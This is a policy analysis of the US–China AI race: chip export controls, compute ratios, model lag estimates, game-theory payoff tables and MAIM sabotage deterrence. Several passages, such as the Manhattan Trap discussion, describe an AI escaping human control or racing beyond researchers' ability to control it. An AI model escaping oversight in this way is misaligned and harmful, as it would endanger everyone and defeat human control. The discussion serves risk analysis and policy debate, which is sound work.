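The safety argument for selling chips to China begins with Taiwan. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that China has a strong reason to leave the island alone as long as it needs chips from TSMC, because a war would probably destroy the factories and cut off supply to both China and the United States. Each chip ban makes China less dependent on TSMC and so gives it less to lose from a war, while America's AI industry remains completely dependent on the company.

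Triolo, like Bauschard, fears that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to a decisive form of AI. He also argues that controls block cooperation on AI safety, and that no set of safeguards can work worldwide without China's government and companies. On this view, the United States should accept a narrower gap because China would have less reason to attack and more reason to agree on rules if it had a stake in the same supply chain.

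Shared dependence restrains China only if China stays dependent, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it does not intend to. Triolo's claim about cooperation is also too strong, since Washington took steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing in September 2026, after four years of controls. Even if shared dependence discourages war, it does not give developers a reason to test their models more carefully. Chip sales might give them one if Washington tied the sales to safety standards, but the conditions it announced for the H200 concerned customers, quantities and American supply. Without safety conditions, sales that brought Chinese labs level with American ones could lower the risk of a war over Taiwan and still produce the neck-and-neck race that Amodei fears.

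## The case that no size of lead makes a race safe

Amodei wants a wide gap and Huang would tolerate a narrower one, but both want the United States in front. Other critics think the size of the gap is the wrong target. Some doubt that Washington would ever consider its lead large enough to slow down. Others argue that a race for decisive power endangers even the winner, partly because a large lead gives the other side a reason to attack.

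### No agreed point at which to stop

People in Washington could not tell Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, how large a lead would be enough, but they wanted to enlarge it through stricter export controls and measures against distillation, so that the United States would feel more comfortable about slowing down. Qian infers from American policy that the working answer is "the larger, the better".

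Qian's explanation is that Americans judge the race by more than model quality. Chinese models have trailed on general tests throughout the past year, yet people keep describing China as about to catch up. When its models look safely behind, people worry instead about resources that might speed China up later, such as talent, electricity and data, or about areas where it might win with weaker models, such as commercial use and adoption.

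Qian thinks many of these worries are mistaken. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips and memory. Chhabra told senators that China was meaningfully behind only in compute, but Qian sees a deficit in talent too. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.

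Data is a similar case. Chinese and American labs train largely on the same mostly Western internet, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content. Raw text also matters less than it used to, because developers now put much of their compute into post-training, a later stage that requires specialised data. China's industry for producing such data is young.

If Qian is right, better measurements of the gap won't make Washington comfortable, and "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Qian's claim is about political behaviour and rests partly on conversations during one trip. Even if it is correct, a lead could still be useful. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead needs no threshold, since each extra month of lead is another month by which they could slow down. But the rule only covers how long a government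 can slow down, so one that expects a larger lead next year can always decide to wait before doing so.

Congress could answer Qian by fixing a number in advance, for example with a speed limit that takes effect once the lead reaches 12 months. It would then have to choose what to measure because, as Bauschard points out, the United States might have the best model for difficult mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

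### Dangers for the winner

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that even if Washington chose a target and reached it, the result could be disastrous. The argument starts from the premises of people who favour racing. Katzke and Futerman grant that the first state to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a state would have no reason to race without these assumptions, but that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

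The first danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, betting that the war would stay limited.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would not need to race either. The leader might hide its progress, which is difficult for a project of that size. Or the rival might believe it could still win, which requires a close race.

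This reasoning challenges the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants. A large lead gives the leader time to be careful that it wouldn't have in a close race, but it also gives the follower more reason to attack. Theft creates a similar problem. If the follower can steal the leader's models, the lead may vanish, and if it can't, force becomes more attractive.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that decisive power makes losing control of an AI system both more harmful and more likely. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped. To stay ahead of every rival's AI, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to develop new methods of control. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, and he says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks too. Bauschard is therefore not quite fair in saying that Amodei contradicts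 himself by assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing.

A superintelligence that did obey would still give its controllers enormous power at home. Those controllers might be one company, a project leader or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely. A lead over China does not remove this danger. It could give Congress and the courts time to set up oversight, but a government still racing would want speed and secrecy.

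Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes safety research less useful. Testing a model for dangerous abilities achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the model fails. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. Even a complete technical solution to alignment would leave other dangers, such as deliberate misuse and preventive war, that require laws and agreements, which also take time.

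These arguments apply to a race for decisive power, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from keeping a general technological advantage. People can want a lead for more modest reasons. Fixing software before attackers get a model like Mythos Preview, for example, does not require military dominance. But in a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which is what a nuclear-armed rival would fear.

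### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Each country might race even if both would be better off without a race, because it expects to do better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the view they oppose with these payoffs, where higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
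|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

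Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because its dangers make racing alone worse than both sides holding back.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Now the United States should race only if it expects China to. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by switching alone. The outcome depends on what each expects of the other, so a government that announces it must win can push its rival into racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded in 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

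The amount of trust needed depends on the payoffs. Let p be the probability that China holds back. With the numbers in the second table, the United States expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own final version of the game gives 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, which raises the threshold to one third. They caution against putting much weight on anything but the order of the numbers. The order is enough to show that a state can hold back without being certain that its rival will, but calculating how likely the rival's restraint must be requires the exact payoffs.

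Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build their final version of the game by changing three payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, but racing remains the better choice for each side. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation and deterrence could reduce the risks further, and only this last change turns the game into a trust dilemma.

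Someone else could judge each step differently. Amodei believes that a country far ahead could take the time to work carefully, which would make being alone in front safer and therefore more attractive. If the payoff for being alone in front rose above the payoff for mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The two tables therefore make the disagreement about large leads more precise, but they cannot resolve it.

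Even in a trust dilemma, each side needs a way to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government doesn't. If the government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of China building its own below 10 percent would reverse that choice.

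Katzke and Futerman expect checks to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. They concede this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites or with much less compute. Inspectors might also learn military secrets, a common reason states reject arms control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want strong enforcement too, such as severe economic sanctions, but acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist.

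### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither side trusts the other to hold back, each might try to stop the other by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this possibility in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each country watches the other's projects and threatens to disable any that might let it dominate. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. A leader that expected this would have less reason to bid for dominance. MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

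*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends deterrence against the objection that the United States and China are only months apart. It argues that if AI systems took over AI research completely, the leader could turn a small lead in time into an overwhelming lead in ability. In Gan's scenario, for example, a follower three months behind ends up behind by half the whole distance. If Beijing reasons this way, it cannot wait for the American lead to grow before it acts.

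MAIM also conflicts with some precautions a careful leader would take. Its supporters advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation. Anthropic, by contrast, delayed its next model partly to protect it from theft. Better security keeps a dangerous model out of other hands, but it may also convince a rival to strike early, before the chance is gone.

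Several critics doubt that MAIM's threats of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's designers acknowledge.

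Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that developers can return to a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed development but did not halt it in any game the critique's author had seen. A short delay may not deter a government that believes its survival is at stake.

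The attacker would also risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 policy under which the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In his RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it misreads what it sees.

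Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself, and that MAIM would make it more manageable through agreed warnings, graduated responses and inspections. They say deterrence can work without exact red lines, as it has with cyberattacks on the American power grid. They also cite projections that AI would need months or years of fully automated research to reach superintelligence, which would leave a rival time to respond.

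The critics weaken the case for MAIM as a plan more than they weaken its warning about large leads. They give good reasons to doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace, but a frightened government might still try sabotage, and a failed attempt could start a war. But if Chinese leaders expect sabotage to fail and bring retaliation, they have a strong reason to tolerate an American lead. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking find no sense that strategic defeat is approaching.

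Supporters of a large compute lead can argue that a follower with few chips is less able to race, however frightened it is. But the follower may still be able to train one competitive model, as RAND's comparison with production lines suggested, and one may be enough for a dangerous gamble. A shortage of AI chips also does little to prevent an attack by missiles or spies.

Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. This policy would not require an overwhelming lead, and Mazarr expects it to calm both sides because neither would fear a sudden defeat.

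### Would the winner dominate?

Mazarr is confident because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Scientists will still have to validate discoveries and factories make products, so a better model may take years to become a military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that being first would be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29.

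A leader might never get far enough ahead to be safe, for several reasons. Followers can copy or steal its models. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level protects against the best-resourced governments. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons. And a leader that used AI to improve AI very quickly might lose control of it before it could use its advantage.

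*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If so, neither side would need to fear total domination. But the paper notes that a government might still be quick to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis if it wrongly believed they were vulnerable.

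If winning would not be decisive, the arguments for and against racing are both weaker. A country has less to gain from being first, and its rival has less reason to go to war to prevent it. A lead of a few months might then give defenders time to fix software without threatening anyone's survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's levels suggest that a much larger lead would be more threatening, so the size of the gap would still matter.

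The argument therefore depends on how quickly a lead of months could become a lead of many levels. Wildeford and Delaney describe 2022 to 2025 as a period of manageable progress in which no country built up a large lead, which supports the gradual view for those years. But Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If that continues, past progress is a poor guide to what a six-month lead would be worth.

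## How large the lead is, in chips and in months

In 2026, analysts estimated the American lead in compute at between 7:1 and 100:1, depending mainly on whose chips they counted. They estimated that China's AI models lagged by between almost nothing and nine months, depending mainly on how they measured the models' ability.

### Which chips, and whose

The highest ratios come from comparing how much computing power each country produces. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in August 2026 that the United States produced 50 to 100 times as much as China. But China uses far more than it makes, since its companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Counting all the computing power each country could use, IFP put the ratio at about 10 to 1.

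IFP's figure of 16 to 1 came two months later. As ChinaTalk explains, it compares the top American labs with the Chinese labs and counts the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. A ratio between labs can exceed the ratio between countries if a few American developers hold an unusually large share of their country's chips, so IFP's figure does not show that the lead had grown.

The 11 to 1 ratio in Anthropic's paper is a forecast from a study of how much more compute America would have than China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Even with tighter controls, the ratio is below 16 to 1, so the study probably counted a wider group of users than just the top labs.

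Epoch AI instead used customs records and production data to estimate where new AI hardware ended up. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, Epoch found that the United States received about 72 percent of the computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent, a ratio of more than 7 to 1. Because this is a count by location, China's share leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, in Malaysia for example. By the same count, the American share of new computing power was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

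Nobody knows exactly how much compute China has. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that IFP's October study put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated about 2.7 million by adding up shipments, domestic production, smuggled chips and rented chips.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague then checked that number by estimating how much computing Chinese AI requires. Serving users would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips in service are busy about 55 percent of the time, so serving users takes 431,000 of them, and training takes about 128,000 more. The estimate assumes that only 20 percent of China's chips are in service at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

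The two methods agree closely, but the second depends heavily on that 20 percent share. The same work would imply 5.6 million chips if the share were 10 percent and 1.9 million if it were 30 percent. IFP's higher figure falls within that range.

### Chips in one place

A national total also includes many chips that would be little use for training a frontier model. The H100-equivalent counts only a chip's peak calculations per second. Training also depends on fast memory and on the connections between chips, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

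Huang has argued that China could make up for weaker chips by linking 4 or 10 times as many, since it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes too few AI chips for this. Chinese companies would have to pool their chips more than any American lab has, while competing fiercely with each other.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much compute China can assemble in one place with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

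Epoch worked largely from satellite images. It measured the cooling equipment to find how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that estimated their electrical power. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. As a check, Epoch compared its power estimate with the size of the site's substation and backup generators.

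Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. The ratio is close to IFP's 16 to 1 only by coincidence, since it compares one site on each side and leaves out every chip that Chinese companies rent. Horinger holds less than 2 percent of the Chinese total that IFP estimated. But the comparison shows how hard it would be to train a very large model on Chinese chips alone. RAND estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly three times as many as Horinger has.

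Huawei's chips also use power less efficiently. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power, so a Chinese site would have about 40 percent as much compute as an American one with the same power supply. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, by which time Colossus 2 will also have grown.

Production forecasts suggest that the gap in domestic chips will remain large. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia would therefore produce about 100 times as much computing power in total. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still produce about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

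### How far behind the models are

The most detailed measurements of the lag use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For a given day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model so far. It then finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between the two days.

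OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, when the lag peaked at 14 months. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and never fell below four.

The lag on a single day can mislead, because it grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. In mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag stood at eight months. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models only every few weeks or months, while the abilities behind them may grow more smoothly.

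Later estimates are similar. Ahmed reported in November 2026 that Epoch put GLM 5.3, a leading Chinese model, six to seven months behind, and that the lag might grow to nine months. DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The lag in months can shrink even when the gap in ability does not. In mid-December 2025, the best Chinese model was almost nine index points and eight months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons cover much the same competitors. The gap in points had hardly changed, but American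 developers had covered it in half the time.

Release dates may also make the American lead look shorter than it is. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the lead, which would raise Epoch's average from seven months to nine. The adjustment is a personal estimate, because outsiders rarely know when a lab finished a model.

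Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, concludes that the gap has "effectively closed", as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. Their scores were 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

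The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,500 points to every model's score would halve the percentage without changing any model. The 39-point difference is more informative. Under the usual formula for such ratings, it means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Many customers might hardly notice the difference, which helps Chinese companies sell their models. But everyday questions rarely test the abilities that worry governments, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

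### Turning a ratio into months

IFP estimates that 16 times as much compute should put American labs about 13 months ahead. They are only about half that far ahead, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

To convert chips to months, IFP looked at how scores on Epoch's index have risen with compute. A simple rule approximates this method. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, and the best models gain points at a steady pace, then every doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead. A ratio of 16 is four doublings and gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds 3.25 months. For a ratio R, the lead is 3.25 × log₂ R months.

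By this rule, if chip sales to China cut the ratio from 16 to 8, the lead would shrink by 3.25 months, from 13 to 9.75. The table gives the lead for the other ratios.

| What the ratio compares | Ratio | Lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| New computing power located in each country, 2022 to mid-2026 | 7 to 1 | 9 months |
| All compute each country can use | 10 to 1 | 11 months |
| Compute of the top labs | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
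| Production, low estimate | 50 to 1 | 18 months |
| Production, high estimate | 100 to 1 | 22 months |

Under this rule, disagreements about the ratio matter less than they seem to. A ratio of 16 is more than twice a ratio of 7, but the lead it implies is only about four months longer. The United States also gains little time from each new data centre when its lead is already large. To add 3.25 months, it would have to double its compute while China's stayed the same.

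The rule is consistent with two of IFP's other conclusions. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months under the rule, which is the same as IFP's figure for distillation.

The second check is less exact. In its August report, IFP wrote that raising the ratio from 10 to well over 100 would add "several months" to a lead of about 8 months. The rule gives about 11 months for a ratio of 100. IFP also cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add another 7 months, and concluded that the lead might exceed two years in the best case. A total above 24 months would require the extra compute to add at least 9, which fits the rule reasonably well.

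But the August figures also imply that a ratio of 10 would give a 15-month lead without distillation, or 4.5 months for each doubling of the ratio. Halving the ratio might therefore shorten the US lead by about 3 to 4.5 months.

### Where the rule may fail

The rule assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods is where the leader was when its effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) was a sixteenth of what it is now. For that to be 13 months ago, the leader's effective compute must have grown about 13-fold a year. A fourfold yearly increase in chips and a threefold gain in efficiency would come close, at twelvefold.

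Researchers disagree about the efficiency part. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. If so, a lab with few chips benefits less from the same discovery than a lab with many, so a compute lead is worth more than the rule implies.

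Labs trained today's models on chips they installed months ago, when the American share of new computing power was smaller. The present lag may therefore reflect a smaller compute lead than today's. If the American share keeps growing, the lag should lengthen even if nothing else changes.

The rule would probably fail completely if AI did most AI research. Chips would then run the researchers as well as their experiments, so a lab with more chips would improve faster every month, and its lead in ability would keep growing even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

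The lead might look smaller when measured in months, however. If AI researchers doubled the pace of progress, each doubling of compute would be worth about 1.6 months instead of 3.25. A short lag could then correspond to a large difference in ability, as in Gan's scenario.

### One good model or many copies

All these estimates concern the best model each country can build. Lennart Heim, who wrote the RAND commentary comparing chips to production lines, argues that America's main advantage is how many copies of its models it can run. A country with far fewer chips can still match a single American model, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models.

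Suppose an American developer has 1.6 million chips and a Chinese one has 100,000. If training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips for three months, the Chinese developer would have to stop all its other work to train one. The American developer could train the same model and still have 1.5 million chips for customers and experiments. After training, it could run up to 16 times as many copies of an equally good model. If the next model needs 200,000 chips for three months, the Chinese developer will have to train for six months or find more chips.

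Heim describes the copies as "virtual employees", whose number depends directly on compute. With ten times as much compute as China, the United States could put ten times as many to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research. His chart suggests a lower ratio of about 6.4 to 1, with 77 percent of capacity in the United States and 12 percent in China.

DeepSeek, for example, acknowledged when it released V4 that it did not have enough chips to serve the Pro version to most customers. Heim was less accurate about the models. He expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but they ended that year about eight months behind on Epoch's index.

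The number of copies of an AI model that a country can run matters more for some uses than for others. A government might need only a modest number to search for weaknesses in a rival's power grid, so a large compute lead offers limited protection against that. It would need far more to automate scientific research or a large part of the economy, so a lead in total compute would matter most for those uses, even if the best Chinese and American models were equally capable.

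### Can efficiency replace chips?

Many observers credit China's progress to clever engineering. DeepSeek claimed it trained the model that shocked markets in January 2025 for only $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. He pointed out that Chinese labs have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine, and that researchers from China are heavily represented at the leading AI conferences.

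A follower also benefits because matching an old result takes less compute each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's model after about eight months without adding chips, which is close to the lag Epoch measures. At 16-fold a year, it would take twelve months, and at threefold, about two and a half years. Readers disputed the estimate. One thought the cost of reaching a benchmark score could plausibly fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but that such figures overstate the improvement in algorithms.

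The main reply is that American labs become more efficient too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that if both sides improve their methods equally, a lab with ten times the compute still has ten times the effective compute. Chinese labs would have to improve faster than American ones to narrow the gap, and there is little reason to expect this because they can run fewer experiments.

Chinese labs can also borrow methods. Epoch notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But when DeepSeek publishes a more efficient method, American labs can borrow it too, and apply it to many more chips. So an innovation narrows the gap only while the follower keeps it to itself or uses it better than the leader does.

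This reply shows that efficiency alone is unlikely to let China catch up, but not how much efficiency has helped so far. If Chinese labs got four times as much out of each chip as American labs do, the rule would predict a lag of 6.5 months even without distillation. The lag alone is therefore not enough to tell whether efficiency or distillation explains it. IFP estimated the effect of distillation partly from DeepSeek's own experiments with it, and ChinaTalk describes such evidence as useful but scarce.

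## How chips and capability reach the rival

In October 2026, IFP forecast that chips designed in America would supply about 65 percent of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more abroad. They also design their own, which factories in China, Taiwan and South Korea make for them. Advances in AI itself reach them mainly through the answers that American models give and the research that American labs publish. Since 2022 Washington has written rules against each of the chip routes, but it has mostly left AI companies to defend their own models.

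### Rules written one loophole at a time

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, covering advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making such chips in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated the aim of keeping the chips out of weapons programmes and high-tech surveillance without unduly disturbing ordinary trade. BIS therefore had to draw a line between AI chips and other chips, and Nvidia could design chips that fell just below it.

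The first limit depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed those connections and kept selling China chips that calculated about as fast as before. In October 2023, BIS switched to performance density, roughly the computing power per square millimetre of chip, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. To stop resale to China, BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* criticised the Trump administration for blocking that chip in 2025, a decision the administration reversed within months.

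The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to control AI chips worldwide by dividing countries into tiers and capping exports to many of them. It also required licences to export the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That November, BIS (2025) also suspended, for one year, a rule that extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

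### Licensed sales

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 and began to judge each application separately (BIS, 2026). A chip qualifies for this review if its memory speed and its total processing performance (TPP) are both below set limits. TPP is the chip's peak calculation rate multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The TPP limit is 21,000, and the H200 scores 15,832.

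Sellers may ship to China at most half the volume of a given chip that they sell to American customers. They must also show that American buyers will not face a shortage, and have the chips independently tested in the United States.

The US approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so the licences covered roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the 4.6 million that IFP estimates China has. It is unclear how many of the chips arrived, and China may have received far fewer than the US approved because the Chinese government discouraged purchases.

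According to ChinaTalk, a House disclosure in November 2026 showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for another 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned every application without acting on it.

Some chips need no licence. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a type normally used for games and design, because the cards fall just under the limits. They are poorly suited to training a frontier model, which needs fast connections between thousands of chips, but companies can use them to run models that answer customers' questions, which frees better chips for training.

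### Smuggling

Smuggled chips may supply about a fifth of China's computing power. The share is uncertain because the trade leaves few records and the known cases vary widely in size. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. Their network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, which is about 6,000 at the $27,000 that Chinese companies were ready to pay for an H200.

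Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Southeast Asia, could be a far larger case. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 chips at the same price. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, but it is not yet clear how many of the chips Chinese companies ended up using.

Megaspeed's business also makes it hard to distinguish smuggling from renting. A middleman that buys chips in its own name can ship them to China, or keep them in Malaysia and sell Chinese customers time on them. Until November 2026, shipping them was plainly illegal and renting them out was arguably legal, though Chinese customers got the same computing power either way.

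Governments can reduce smuggling if the countries that chips pass through help. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that drop may have occurred because Chinese companies used the chips in those countries instead of importing them.

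### Renting abroad

A company can use chips without importing them by renting servers in a foreign data centre, sending its data there and bringing back the trained model. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

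For years American law seemed to let Chinese companies rent remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a provider of computing capacity does not ship the user any goods, software or technology, so the export rules do not cover the service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that advice as widely cited. The rules of October 2023 forbade exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting the chips to such an entity.

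Chinese companies soon turned to renting chips in other companies' data centres. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. Malaysia alone had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* stated that sellers needed a licence to supply chips to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. This requirement applied to chips for a Chinese company's own data centres, so the company could still rent chips in someone else's.

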